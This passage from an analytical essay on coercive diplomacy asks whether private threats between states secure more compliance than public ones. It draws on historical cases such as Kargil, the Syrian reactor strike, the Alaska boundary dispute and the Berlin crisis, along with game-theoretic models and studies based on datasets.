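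These accounts support, at most, the claim that Kargil worsened a struggle between Sharif and the army that ended in a coup. They do not establish that Sharif would have survived if he had refused Clinton, since he would then have had to answer for a losing war and for Pakistan's isolation. Nor can the coup be blamed on a failure of secrecy, because the American demand was public from early on. The case is better evidence that a cover story written for the public gives a leader little protection from an army that knows the facts. Without needing a leak, Musharraf later claimed that Sharif had lost on the political front a war the army was winning on the ground, a claim that a columnist in SDPI's *Kargil Redux* calls dishonest.

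### How secrets get out

A separate negotiation during the same war was meant to be completely secret. India itself demanded that the intruders leave, and backed the demand with artillery and air strikes. The Indian journalist R. K. Mishra and the retired Pakistani diplomat Niaz Naik privately discussed how Pakistan could comply, including a ceasefire with safe passage for the withdrawing fighters. Then someone in Islamabad leaked the talks, as Outlook India's *Backroom Boomerangs* reported at the time.

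The leak embarrassed the coercer as well as the target. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee had publicly insisted that India would not negotiate until the intruders left. According to Reshi, in *Retrospectively Raghubir*, the opposition Congress party accused him of misleading the country and sending the wrong signals to soldiers in the middle of a battle. With an Indian election due that autumn, the opposition had even more reason than usual to use the story.

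Pakistan's foreign secretary at the time, Shamshad Ahmad, has alleged that a colleague passed the draft agreement to the Americans, who then insisted on a withdrawal without the face-saving terms. The Kashmir Times' *Trump's Boast Rekindles Kargil's Buried Secret*, an opinion piece that reports his allegation, adds that Washington wanted the credit for ending the war. That motive is unproven, and the Americans had a simpler reason to oppose the terms, since they did not want to reward Pakistan for the incursion. But the desire for credit is a general problem for secret deals. A prime minister who quietly gets a neighbour to stop jamming airliners would be admired by voters for it, but only if somebody reveals the deal.

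Politicians are tempted to talk even when talking could be dangerous. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building, and Israel refused to acknowledge the raid. Benjamin Netanyahu, then the leader of the opposition, soon revealed on television, deliberately or by a slip, that he had known about it, according to Ynetnews' *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007*. President George W. Bush confirmed in his 2010 memoir that the target was a reactor, as WGBH's *Israel Acknowledges Having Bombed a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor in 2007* (2018) notes. Israel admitted the strike in 2018. DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* suggests two possible reasons: a forthcoming memoir by Ehud Olmert, the prime minister who had ordered the strike, and a wish to send Iran a message.

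A target may also expose a private message when public defiance looks more useful than keeping quiet. In March 2022 Pakistan's ambassador in Washington reported in a cable that a senior American diplomat had told him "all will be forgiven" if a no-confidence vote removed Prime Minister Imran Khan, and that things would otherwise be difficult. Gupta's *Cypher leak* recounts that Khan told a rally he was the victim of a foreign conspiracy and threatened to publish the cable. He lost the vote in April, and the text leaked later. Whether the remark was a demand remains in dispute, but Khan treated it as one and gained more from denouncing it than from keeping it quiet.

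Finally, once a leader has secretly yielded, the coercer can demand more by threatening to reveal the concession, which could damage the leader at home. Clinton instead used his second press statement to threaten Sharif with public blame if he refused. In either case, the leader needs some assurance that the coercer will stay quiet if he complies.

### What would make the coercer's silence believable

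A target that expects the secret to come out gains little from hearing the demand in private, since the humiliation is only postponed. It may even end up worse off, because a leader whose secret concession is exposed has to answer both for yielding and for hiding it. Mikhail Troitskiy, whose talk on negotiations over Ukraine appears in the Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program's *Secrecy and Mediation in the Russo-Ukrainian War*, warns that people at home can feel blindsided by a deal negotiators have hidden for too long.

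Postponing disclosure still has some value. A president who faces an election in six months may care far more about a leak this week than about a historian's book in twenty years. Riedel's account of the Blair House meeting made the front pages of The Washington Post and The Times of London, but the army had already overthrown Sharif and sent him into exile, so the disclosure could not cost him his office. The account reappeared as *American diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House* in a 2010 volume edited by Peter Lavoy.

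A coercer's promise of silence is easiest to believe when the coercer would also suffer from exposure. Vajpayee had as much reason as Sharif to hide the back channel, because it contradicted his public position. A coercer that has promised something embarrassing in return also has reason to keep quiet. But this shared interest in secrecy restrains only the two leaders, not their rivals. Officials in Delhi did not much regret the end of the Mishra–Naik talks, and hardliners there read Vajpayee's willingness to meet Naik as weakness.

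Future dealings also give a coercer a reason to keep quiet. If it publishes one private exchange, the next government it approaches will assume it will do so again. This concern matters most to a foreign ministry that expects to deal with the same countries for decades, and least to a politician about to leave office. It does not restrain former officials. Within about five years of the Blair House meeting, both Riedel and Talbott had described Sharif's distress in print.

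The third safeguard is to tell very few people. Before the 2007 strike, Olmert's circle signed non-disclosure agreements, and the American officials who studied the question could not take documents out of the White House Situation Room. Even so, according to a senior Israeli intelligence official, an American journalist asked the Israeli embassy in early September whether Israel knew of a Syrian reactor. The Israeli cabinet then decided it could not wait any longer.

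*Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) models a state that pursues hostile policies behind a friendly front. Officials in different offices have to communicate to plan and carry out any foreign policy, and outsiders may detect this communication and punish the state for what they learn. The state can lower that risk by monitoring its officials and restricting what they tell each other, but the resulting policy may be much worse. The model therefore implies that a friendly front is itself some evidence of friendly intentions, especially where policymaking is hard to conceal.

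Yoder and Spaniel write about hiding plans from other states, but a leader who hides a concession from his own public faces much the same trade-off. He cannot freely ask his engineers which parts of a programme he could give up with the least loss, or his lawyers what a promise would commit him to. He also cannot prepare legislators to defend the decision if it comes out. Any office he leaves uninformed may unknowingly work against him.

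Something similar had happened in Pakistan before the war. Naik later claimed, in remarks reported in Outlook India's *LoC As Border*, that India and Pakistan had been close to a secret agreement on Kashmir. The army did not know about the talks, and Sharif learned how large the Kargil operation was only when it went wrong. Naik may have exaggerated how close the agreement was, but the civilian government and the army had hidden incompatible policies from each other.

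### Open secrets and the Syrian reactor

Full secrecy means that outsiders do not know what happened. An open secret is one that many people know or strongly suspect but no government officially confirms. The political scientist Austin Carson examines open secrets in *Secret Wars* (2018). During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. The United States detected them but kept the secret until it declassified the documents about half a century later, according to Lawfare's review of the book.

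Carson explains this by a shared wish to keep the war limited. Shulsky (2019), in a review of *Secret Wars*, summarises Carson's reasoning that a government avoids stirring up hawkish opinion in both countries by not publicising its rival's covert intervention. In another review, Preble notes Carson's view that most attempts at concealment fail among the governments involved and that the secrecy applies mainly to the public.

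Full secrecy is more comfortable for a leader under threat, but it ends with the first leak. An open secret can survive many leaks because his opponents still have only rumours and foreign newspapers to cite against his denial. White House officials helped Sharif in this way when they would not say whether he had admitted to having troops in Kargil. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, writes that by agreeing to withdraw, Sharif gave up the pretence that Pakistan had no control over the fighters, but he was still using it on television eight days later.

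Israel stayed silent after its 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor for a similar reason. According to PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*, the orders at the pre-mission briefing were that nobody should attribute the operation to Israel, to reduce the risk of all-out war. Israeli officials reasoned that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would prefer to keep the matter quiet. He had built the reactor without reporting it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and its loss was humiliating. If Israel did not boast about the strike, he could deny that the reactor had ever existed and would not have to retaliate.

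Syria first announced that its defences had driven off Israeli aircraft. Three weeks later, Assad said the aircraft had hit an unused military building. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*, the secret began to come out almost immediately, and in April 2008 the CIA gave a detailed public briefing, with a video, on why the building was a reactor. Syria never retaliated. It stayed silent even after Israel admitted the strike in 2018, according to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad's Deafening Silence*.

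This fits the Israeli reasoning, but it is hard to know how much the silence contributed. Assad may have judged that he would lose a war. The CIA briefing did not provoke him either, which could mean that the dangerous moment had passed, or that his pride was never the main constraint.

The raid is also poor evidence that secrecy helps a coercer win compliance, because Israel made no demand. It wanted to spare Assad the need to retaliate. It had rejected diplomacy partly because any approach would have told him that Israel had found the reactor, and he could then have put air defences around it or a kindergarten next to it. A private demand always gives this kind of warning, which matters a good deal when the programme is secret.

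Assad also had an easier task than a leader who complies with a demand, because he only had to do nothing to keep up his story. Sharif had to bring soldiers down from the mountains, and they were commanded by the general who overthrew him three months later.

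## Whether a threat made in private can still compel

Even perfect secrecy does not help the coercer if the target thinks the threat is a bluff. The third premise is that a target will still believe a private threat enough for it to matter, and the fourth is that the coercer gains more from privacy than it loses. Game theory supports both premises under fairly specific conditions. The few direct tests suggest that publicity adds less credibility than theorists long assumed, though they measure belief, not compliance.

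### The case for going public

A bluffer can make a threat as easily as anyone else. Trager quotes Thomas Schelling's remark that words are "not inherently credible when they emanate from an adversary".

A public threat avoids this problem, as Fearon argued, by tying the coercer's hands. In the transmitter example, a prime minister who does not intend to close the ports has a reason not to promise it on television, and one who has promised may close them only to avoid embarrassment. Both effects make the threat more believable. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimate audience costs for individual countries with a model of repeated crises. They find that higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because they commit it to standing firm, which pushes its opponent to back down. The estimates depend on the assumption that governments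 behave roughly as they do in the model.

A leader whose hands are tied by a public threat may also end up fighting a war that a quiet retreat would have avoided. Earlier models assumed that one side got all of whatever was in dispute or none of it. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, argue that when countries can split it, a public commitment becomes a way to demand a larger share, so bluffers have a reason to make one too.

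Suppose the target holds 100 kilometres of coast that the coercer wants, and each side has an even chance of winning a war for all of it. The fighting itself would harm the target as much as losing 20 kilometres. The equivalent harm would be 10 kilometres for a determined coercer and 30 for a reluctant one, and the target doesn't know which it faces. A determined coercer will fight if offered less than 40 kilometres, a reluctant one will settle for 20, and the target would give up as much as 70 to avoid war.

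A determined coercer could try to prove its resolve by publicly committing to get 60 kilometres. But a reluctant coercer would make the same commitment, because the target would rather hand over 60 kilometres than fight. Only a commitment to more than 70 would deter the reluctant coercer from copying it, and the target would fight rather than concede that much, so proving resolve this way would lead to war.

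A modest public commitment can still help keep the peace, even if the target learns nothing from it about which kind of coercer it faces. If both kinds commit to at least 30, the target can no longer buy off the reluctant one with 20. Offering 30 saves it only 10 kilometres compared with the 40 that would satisfy either coercer, so it has less reason to risk a low offer. If Tarar and Leventoğlu are right, a coercer that keeps its demand private gives up bargaining leverage more than a way of proving its resolve. Their result may not apply to demands that the parties cannot split, such as a demand that a ruler resign.

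### Kurizaki's game

The standard argument for going public considers only the coercer's audience. Kurizaki gives the target an audience as well.

A simplified game, with numbers not taken from any published study, shows how this works. The coercer chooses to make a public threat, a private threat, or no threat. If threatened, the target concedes or refuses. If it refuses, the coercer either carries out the threat or backs down. After a public threat, the coercer's leader incurs an audience cost for backing down, and the target's leader incurs the humiliation cost for conceding. After a private threat, neither leader incurs a cost unless the story leaks.

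In the transmitter example, the country could go on jamming even with the ports closed. Suppose instead that the target has a weapons programme and that the threatened punishment, perhaps an air strike, would destroy it. As before, v is the value of the programme, c the further harm that the punishment would do, h the humiliation cost, q the chance of a leak and p the target's estimate of the chance that the threat is real. A target that refuses keeps the programme with probability 1 − p and suffers the punishment with probability p, so refusing is worth (1 − p)v − pc. Conceding in public is worth −h. The target therefore concedes to a public threat when

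p ≥ (v + h) / (v + c)

and to a private one when

p ≥ (v + qh) / (v + c).

If v is 10, c is 30 and h is 10, the target concedes to a public threat when it thinks the chance of punishment is at least 50 percent. For a private threat, that threshold falls to 25 percent if there is no risk of a leak, and to 40 percent if the chance of a leak is 60 percent.

The target judges the chance of punishment by how coercers behave. Imagine 100 governments that could be making this threat. If the target refused, 35 would carry out the threat whether it was public or private, 20 would do so only if it was public, to avoid backing down publicly, and 45 would back down either way. A government loses nothing by bluffing in private, so all 100 are willing to make the threat privately, and the target learns nothing from hearing it. But the target already knew that 35 of the 100 would carry out a private threat,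 so it puts the chance of punishment at 35 percent. If all 100 made the threat publicly, the figure would be 55 percent.

| How the coercer makes the threat | Belief needed for the target to concede | Belief the target has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly | 0.50 | 0.55 | Concedes |
| Privately, with no leak | 0.25 | 0.35 | Concedes |
| Privately, with a 60 percent chance of a leak | 0.40 | 0.35 | Refuses |

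A private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one because the target may concede without being certain that the threat is real. If a 25 percent chance is enough to make it concede, a public threat that is certain to be real would get the coercer no more than the leak-proof private threat does at 35 percent. Trager summarises Kurizaki's result similarly, saying that a private threat neither raises the target's estimate of the chance that the coercer will follow through nor reduces it to zero.

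Privacy can also prevent wars that neither side wants. If the harm from humiliation were 25 instead of 10, the target would concede to a public threat only if it thought punishment at least 87.5 percent likely. At 55 percent it would refuse, and 20 of the 100 coercers would attack only because they had made their threats in public. Some bluffers would foresee the refusal and keep quiet, making the remaining threats more believable. But as long as the target refused some threats, a few of these attacks would still happen. The same harm from humiliation would not affect the target's response to a private threat that cannot leak.

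The leaky threat in the table fails narrowly, and would succeed if the chance of a leak were 40 percent or less. The table may also slightly understate the threat's credibility. A coercer that expects a leak has some reason to fear embarrassment if it backs down, so a few of the 20 governments that care about embarrassment might carry out even a private threat. If the target expected two of them to do so, its estimate would rise to 37 percent, and with five it would reach 40 percent, which is enough for the threat to succeed.

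A bigger weakness is that the target may draw conclusions from the coercer's choice to speak privately. If the 35 serious governments always made their threats in public, private threats would come only from governments that would not carry them out, and the target could safely ignore them. Private threats work in this game only if serious coercers make them too. Serious coercers have good reason to do so if a private demand gets the same concession with less risk of war, but they will stop if targets begin to dismiss such demands. A government known for making threats in public may therefore find that targets don't take its private ones seriously.

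### The Alaska boundary, 1903

Kurizaki illustrates his argument with a dispute over the boundary between Alaska and Canada. According to Milestone Documents' commentary on *Theodore Roosevelt: Letter to Oliver Wendell Holmes*, the United States, Britain and Canada had all regarded the disputed territory as American since the United States bought Alaska in 1867. After gold prospectors rushed to the Klondike in the late 1890s, Canada claimed part of the territory, including access to deep water. Britain, which still conducted Canada's foreign policy, felt obliged to support the claim because Canada had helped it fight the Boers in southern Africa.

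President Theodore Roosevelt thought the claim outrageous, but he wanted Britain as a friend. In March 1902 he sent soldiers to the area "as quietly and unostentatiously as possible". The following January the two governments agreed to put the question to a tribunal, and the *Convention between the United States and Great Britain* (1903) called for "six impartial jurists of repute". Three were Americans, enough to block any decision, and the others were two Canadians and Lord Alverstone, the Lord Chief Justice of England.

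Roosevelt then made his threat through friends. On 25 July 1903 he wrote to Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Supreme Court justice who was visiting Britain, and said that Holmes could repeat the contents to Joseph Chamberlain, the British colonial secretary, "privately and unofficially". Roosevelt warned in his *Letter to Oliver Wendell Holmes* (1903) that if the tribunal failed, he would ask Congress for money to "run the boundary on my own hook" and would rule out any later arbitration. He also signalled where the British might gain something, writing that there was "room for argument" about some islands at the mouth of the Portland Channel, but none about Canadian access to deep water, which he compared to a claim on the island of Nantucket. He wrote that he wanted a settlement "with due regard to England's dignity".

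Roosevelt sent the same message by other routes. In his September *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Henry White* (1903), he told an American diplomat in London that if the tribunal deadlocked, he would treat the territory as American and forbid further negotiation. He also had his own voters to consider. An archive entry listed with the *Telegram from John Hay to Joseph Hodges Choate* records that he did not want the dispute to remain unresolved during the coming presidential election.

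Holmes showed Roosevelt's letter to people in Ireland and London. He reported that Chamberlain cared little about the boundary but believed that England had to back Canada, and that Chamberlain thought the letter's implications were grave (*Letter from Oliver Wendell Holmes to Theodore Roosevelt*). Alverstone sided with the Americans in the award of 20 October, and Canada got the two largest of the four islands (United Nations, *The Alaska Boundary Case*, 1903). Holmes wrote to Roosevelt again the next day, saying that Chamberlain could have taken Roosevelt's letter as a threat, although Roosevelt had not meant it as one, and that it might have affected the outcome (Holmes, *Letter from Oliver Wendell Holmes to Theodore Roosevelt*, 1903).

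The case fits the argument. Britain conceded publicly, but the threat behind the concession was private, and a judicial decision let British ministers avoid saying that they had yielded to the United States. The threat was also easy to believe without an audience, because American troops were already in the area and Roosevelt needed only money from Congress to mark the line. As in the simplified game, Britain would have lost the disputed land anyway if it had refused and Roosevelt had carried out the threat.

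The Alaska boundary dispute is weaker evidence that privacy made the difference. Chamberlain did not much care who owned the coast, so v was low for Britain, and London might have given way to a public threat as well. Holmes thought only that the letter might have mattered. It went to Chamberlain, but Alverstone cast the deciding vote. Roosevelt also considered most of the Canadian case legally worthless. If Alverstone agreed, he could have reached the same decision without any pressure.

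Privacy also did not protect Britain from the anger of Canadians, the audience that cared most. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Alaska Boundary Dispute* describes how the two Canadian members refused to sign the decision and how anti-British feeling swept Canada. In the popular Canadian version, as the Hudson Institute summarises it, Roosevelt was a bully and Britain sold Canada out to keep the peace. Canadians did not need to read Roosevelt's letters to reach that conclusion. But they could not vote the British government out, so their anger was less dangerous to the ministers who had yielded than similar anger in Britain would have been.

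### Why private words can carry information

In the simplified game, the target learns nothing new from a private threat. It concedes because it already thought the coercer might be serious. A private threat would be more useful if it could also persuade a target that doubted the coercer's seriousness, and political scientists have suggested several ways it could.

Anne Sartori's explanation is that governments want to keep a reputation for honesty. If other governments catch a state bluffing, they will be less likely to believe its next threat, so it has a reason to save threats for the issues it cares about most. This works even if voters never hear the threat, because the target will remember it. Trager adds that Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith found an extra deterrent to bluffing in democracies, where voters can replace their leaders. A reputation for honesty, like a promise of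 silence, matters least to a leader who will soon leave office.

Trager thinks that reputation matters in diplomacy but that it cannot explain every case. In the autumn of 1876, Russia privately asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The reply was so noncommittal that Germany risked little embarrassment by later staying out of a war. Russia nevertheless expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary from then on, and a Russian diplomat wrote that his government had abandoned the idea of attacking Austria because of the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck's warning.

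Trager's explanation is that the warning endangered Germany's whole relationship with Russia. A state that hears a threat can look for new allies, build weapons, mobilise or even strike first, and a government that cared little about the issue would not want to provoke that. Trager compares this to a job interview. Applicants for a well-paid job will exaggerate their experience if nobody can check it. But an applicant for a pilot's job who lies about flying experience may have to fly a plane, so the employer can put some trust in the answer.

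This explanation implies that a private threat is most informative when the two states have a relationship to lose. Germany and Russia were on good enough terms in 1876 for a cool reply to matter. If two states already arm against each other and expect the worst, another threat may barely change the target's behavior, so a bluffer risks little by making one. Trager therefore accepts that between very hostile states, threats that carry no direct penalty for the speaker sometimes cannot change the other side's mind.

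The 1876 case also concerns deterrence, since Russia had not yet attacked. A warning gives the target time to prepare, which is a bigger problem for compellence than for deterrence. In Trager's model, a determined state may hide its resolve to keep its opponent from preparing for war, even when a clear warning would have persuaded the opponent to comply. Israel kept quiet about the Syrian reactor in 2007 for much the same reason. A target that receives a private warning may therefore wonder why a coercer that could have struck by surprise warned it instead.

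The size of a demand can also be informative. In Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (2013), asking for more brings the chance of a larger concession but lowers the chance of getting a smaller one without a fight. Suppose the president in the transmitter example would readily agree to stop jamming at night but might refuse to dismantle the masts. A neighbour that would be content with an end to night-time jamming risks getting nothing by insisting on the masts. If the neighbour does insist, the president can infer that stopping at night is probably not enough. The inference fails if the president is sure to accept the larger demand, since the neighbour then loses nothing by asking.

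Schelling offered another possibility, using the example of two climbers who are arguing while tied to one rope. A climber who moves closer to the edge might slip and pull the other down, so moving closer shows how much he wants to win. Trager suggests that a private threat can have a similar effect, because it prolongs the dispute and creates a tense atmosphere in which war is more likely.

### What officials believed during the Berlin crisis

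Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, compared private and public threats using the records of a real crisis. They start from the fact that officials are too busy to notice everything an adversary says, which most formal models leave out. The American service that monitored foreign broadcasts recorded more than 10,700 items from the Soviet side about Berlin alone between 1958 and 1963. Many addressed several audiences at once, so an official reading a fierce speech could not be sure whom it was meant to frighten. Private messages arrive less often, and each addresses one government.

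The crisis began in November 1958, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, the part of the city they occupied, deep inside East Germany. He withdrew the ultimatum the next spring and issued another in June 1961. That August the East Germans built the Berlin Wall, and in October Soviet and American tanks faced each other 100 yards apart.

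Private messages from the same period could be very specific. In August 1961, Khrushchev said privately that the Soviet Union would go to war if the Western allies tried to force their way into West Berlin after the Soviets signed a peace treaty with East Germany. He added that it would be ridiculous for 200 million people to die over two million Berliners. His listener learned what would cause a war and that Khrushchev hoped to avoid one.

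Katagiri and Min collected 3,977 State Department documents, which recorded what Soviet officials said in private, and 10,715 transcripts of public statements. They used 3,726 White House documents to measure how worried American leaders were. They classified about 1,900 passages by hand, by whether each expressed a Soviet willingness to use force or showed that American leaders perceived one, and then trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They also found 91 hostile acts reported in the *New York Times*. In 81 of these, the other side stopped or detained military convoys and transports.

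They then tested whether the White House produced more worried documents in weeks with more threats or hostile acts. The average was about 2.5 a week. In the version that counts only statements by high-ranking Soviet officials and controls for other events, one additional hostile act raised the number by 11.6 percent of that average over the long run, an additional private threat by 5.4 percent, and an additional public threat by 2.8 percent. Of the two kinds of threat, only private ones had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero. Public statements also varied more in how threatening they were, which supports the idea that they are noisier.

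Min presents these results as a reversal of the usual ranking, in which public statements are the most credible and private ones the least. The evidence clearly shows that White House officials did not dismiss private threats as empty. The evidence that private threats were more credible than public ones is weaker, because the estimate for public threats is so imprecise that their true effect could be as large as that of private threats.

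The comparison also favours private messages for reasons that have little to do with belief. Soviet officials made far more public statements than private ones, so each public statement would matter less even if together they worried the White House a great deal. American diplomats reported private conversations in cables, which White House staff may have repeated simply because they came through official channels. Katagiri and Min also assume that if threats and worries rose in the same week, the threats helped cause the worries. Events that caused both could explain some of the correlation, although the results mostly hold when the researchers use threats from the week before.

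Hostile acts had the largest effect, but governments can misread those too. Late on 24 October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve. According to Katagiri and Min, the alert puzzled Soviet leaders, many of whom decided that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. The two governments settled the matter through private messages.

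None of this shows whether private threats work. The Western powers stayed in Berlin, so officials could believe that Khrushchev was dangerous and still refuse his demands. He was also threatening them both in public and in private, so the commitments he had already made in speeches could have made his private messages more credible. A coercer who keeps a demand entirely secret has no such speeches to rely on.

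### Why survey respondents answer differently

Survey experiments find that public threats have a small advantage over private ones, or none. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024) reports a conjoint experiment in which 1,203 American citizens judged how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis. In this kind of experiment, researchers describe a situation many times and randomly vary several features at once to see which ones affect people's answers. Both public and private threats made respondents think the country was more likely to stand firm. Public threats had a slightly larger effect, and the difference depended on domestic conditions in the way that audience cost theory predicts.

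A separate conjoint experiment on how leaders construct their threats found almost no difference between public and private delivery. Wording mattered more. Respondents found precise threats more credible and were less convinced by leaders who justified a threat by citing their country's reputation. Precision suits private diplomacy because a coercer can set an exact deadline without voters knowing.

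The survey findings differ from those of the Berlin archives partly because the two measure different things. A survey respondent reads a short description that includes the threat, so nobody can overlook it among 10,000 other statements. The surveys therefore capture only the effect of the political penalty, which favours public threats. White House officials faced both the penalty and the noise of those other statements, which may have cancelled out any advantage of publicity. The officials also already knew a great deal about Khrushchev, whereas respondents had little else to go on.

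The effects of private and public threats are closer than the rankings suggest. In both the archives and the surveys, private threats affect what people believe, and no study finds that publicity makes a large difference. The simplified game assumed that publicity raised the target's estimate of the chance of punishment by 20 percentage points. If the real gap were 5 points, the target would put that chance at 50 percent after a private threat and 55 percent after a public one, and even the threat with a 60 percent chance of a leak would succeed comfortably. But ordinary Americans and White House officials of the early 1960s are a narrow basis for such an estimate, and neither group was deciding whether to give up a prized programme.

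### What the coercer gives up by keeping quiet

Publicity does more than add credibility to a threat. A coercer that states its demand openly can ask other governments for support, and those governments can see whether the target refuses. During the Kargil crisis, public pressure from other governments isolated Pakistan. Pakistan would not have lost foreign support by refusing a completely secret demand, because no other government would have known about it.

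Suppose that a visible refusal costs the target 12 in lost trade, aid or diplomatic backing, on the same scale as the earlier numbers. Call this cost s. The target now concedes to a public threat when

p ≥ (v + h − s) / (v + c),

which comes to 20 percent instead of 50. The leak-proof private threat still requires 25 percent, so publicity now makes the target easier to compel as well as more inclined to believe the threat. Publicity hardens the target only when the humiliation of yielding is greater than the cost of being seen to refuse. A government with many trading partners and an indifferent public might therefore give in more readily to an open demand, while one that has few friends to lose and a proud army might not.

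Secrecy can also weaken the punishment itself. A coercer that needs other countries to close their ports or stop buying the target's oil has to tell their governments something in advance, and a target that sees no such preparations may doubt that the punishment will come. This is much less of a problem for an air strike by a single country than for an embargo.

A coercer can recover some of these losses by keeping the demand secret only as long as the target cooperates. Clinton's threat at Blair House to blame Pakistan publicly worked much like this. With the numbers above, a target that expected exposure only if it refused would lose 12 from exposure by refusing and nothing from exposure by conceding. The programme is worth only 10 to it, so it would concede even if it thought the threat of an air strike was empty. With a 60 percent chance that its concession would leak, it would concede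 if it thought the strike was at least 10 percent likely.

The arrangement depends on the target fearing exposure and trusting the coercer to stay quiet after the target complies. Some leaders would welcome exposure, as Imran Khan's response to the 2022 cable suggests. For such a leader, approval at home could outweigh the foreign support lost by refusing. That would make s negative, and a threat to publish the refusal would make refusing more attractive.

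## Success rates across many disputes, and what they miss

If private demands win more concessions than public ones, the difference should appear across a large enough set of disputes. Scholars have compiled data on hundreds of threats, crises and sanctions, but none of the standard datasets records whether the target received the demand in private. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often states comply with private versus public security demands.

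### What the threat data record

Sechser's dataset is the obvious source because it covers only compellence. Targets complied fully in 41 percent of its episodes. He built it from earlier conflict datasets, case studies and encyclopedias of international conflict. He excludes threats between countries already at war and threats against rebels or terrorist groups. He also excludes cases in which a state first takes what it wants and then tells the other side to accept it, because the other side can comply by doing nothing. He includes bluffs because the target could not be sure at the time that they were bluffs.

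Sechser codes compliance as full, partial or none, and records separately whether the coercer later took by force what the target had refused to give. American-led forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, for example, but the threat that preceded the war counts as a failure.

The other variables cover the participants, the issue in dispute, shows of force, actual violence and whether at least 100 people died on the target's side. None records whether the threat was public. More than 90 percent of the episodes appear in a public news source from the time, such as the *New York Times*, so reporters missed about 20 at most. That figure doesn't measure how many demands were public, because a newspaper can cover a crisis without learning what one government privately told the other, as with Robert Kennedy's warning during the Cuban missile crisis.

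Two of Sechser's comparisons bear indirectly on whether privacy helps a coerced state back down. Threats backed by a show of force or a conspicuous mobilisation succeeded in 81 of 162 episodes (50 percent), while threats without either succeeded in 6 of 48 (12.5 percent). Democratic coercers, whose leaders are supposed to suffer most for a public bluff, got full compliance 40 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for other coercers. Sechser takes these results as a reason to doubt that public commitments work better than moving troops.

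Missing cases could easily distort the 12.5 percent figure. It seems to show that private threats usually fail, since a coercer that wants secrecy will often avoid moving troops. But reporters and historians are less likely to notice a threat that works before any soldier moves. If Sechser's sources missed 36 such successes between 1918 and 2001, fewer than one every two years, the true success rate without a show of force would also be 50 percent. The sources may also have missed quiet threats that the target refused and the coercer then dropped, which would bring the rate back down.

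Larger datasets are less useful here. The Militarized Interstate Dispute dataset lists 1,881 disputes for the same period, but only 124 match an episode in Sechser's. Many of the others are airspace violations or exchanges of fire between border guards, in which neither government made a clear demand. The International Crisis Behavior dataset lists 435 crises, of which 117 match. Sechser points out that both datasets may miss the most successful threats, because they include a dispute only if it led to military action or made war more likely, and neither happens when the target gives in immediately.

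Diplomatic cables capture more of the private side. Gill and Spirling (2014), in *Dimensions of Diplomacy*, analysed about 163,000 leaked American cables from 2005 to 2010, published by WikiLeaks. Roughly 97,000 of them were secret or confidential. Within any subject, the classified cables differed from the unclassified ones mainly in reporting meetings with foreign officials, which suggests that diplomats expect discretion whatever they are discussing. The cables help show how common private diplomacy is, but they do not give a success rate, because they are not records of crisis bargaining and the analysis sorts them by secrecy, not by whether anyone yielded.

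Trager, in *Diplomacy*, comes closer, with data on diplomatic demands and offers from 1900 to 1914 and a comparison of public and private threats. But he studies what governments concluded from such messages, and Katagiri and Min measured how worried the White House was about Berlin. Both questions differ from whether the target complied. *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset* (2026) adds to the public record with statements by American secretaries of state from 1997 to 2026, but it has no counterpart for what they said in private.

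### A hundred invented demands

Even a dataset that marked every demand as private or public would be hard to interpret, because governments do not choose between the two at random.

Suppose coercers make 100 demands in private and the targets meet 40 of them. The coercers repeat the other 60 in public, and the targets meet 12. The success rate is 40 percent in private and 20 percent in public, but the public demands went only to governments that had already refused once. If the coercers had kept pressing those 60 demands in private, perhaps the targets would have met none of them, and going public produced 12 extra concessions. Perhaps they would have met the same 12, and going public made no difference. Or perhaps they would have met 20, and going public led to eight fewer concessions. The success rates are the same in all three cases, so comparing them doesn't show whether privacy helped.

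Lost records distort the comparison in the opposite direction. A government that yields in private has strong reasons to hide it, and the coercer may have promised to keep the secret, but a refusal that leads to a public ultimatum is reported in the newspapers. If half of the 40 quiet successes never come to light, researchers will know of 80 private demands, of which 20 succeeded. How researchers count can affect the comparison even more than lost records do.

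| What the researcher counts | Private demands met | Public demands met |
|---|---|---|
| Every demand, with complete records | 40 of 100 (40%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Every demand, with half the quiet successes lost | 20 of 80 (25%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Each dispute once, by how the coercer made its last demand | 40 of 40 (100%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |

In the last row private demands never fail, simply because every failure has become a public demand.

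Escalation after a refusal makes public demands look less effective than they are, and lost records have the same effect on private ones. The two errors might partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size. Real coercers also abandon some demands after a private refusal, and those failures can go unrecorded, just as quiet successes can.

The Soviet Union's dealings with Finland in 1939 show how escalation affects which disputes a dataset includes. Stalin wanted Finnish territory, including islands and a naval base, to protect Leningrad against a German attack. According to Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Soviet officials started with "friendly persuasion" and soon moved on to threats of war. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. The dispute is in Sechser's dataset because of the threats, and it would not have qualified if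 the friendly persuasion had worked.

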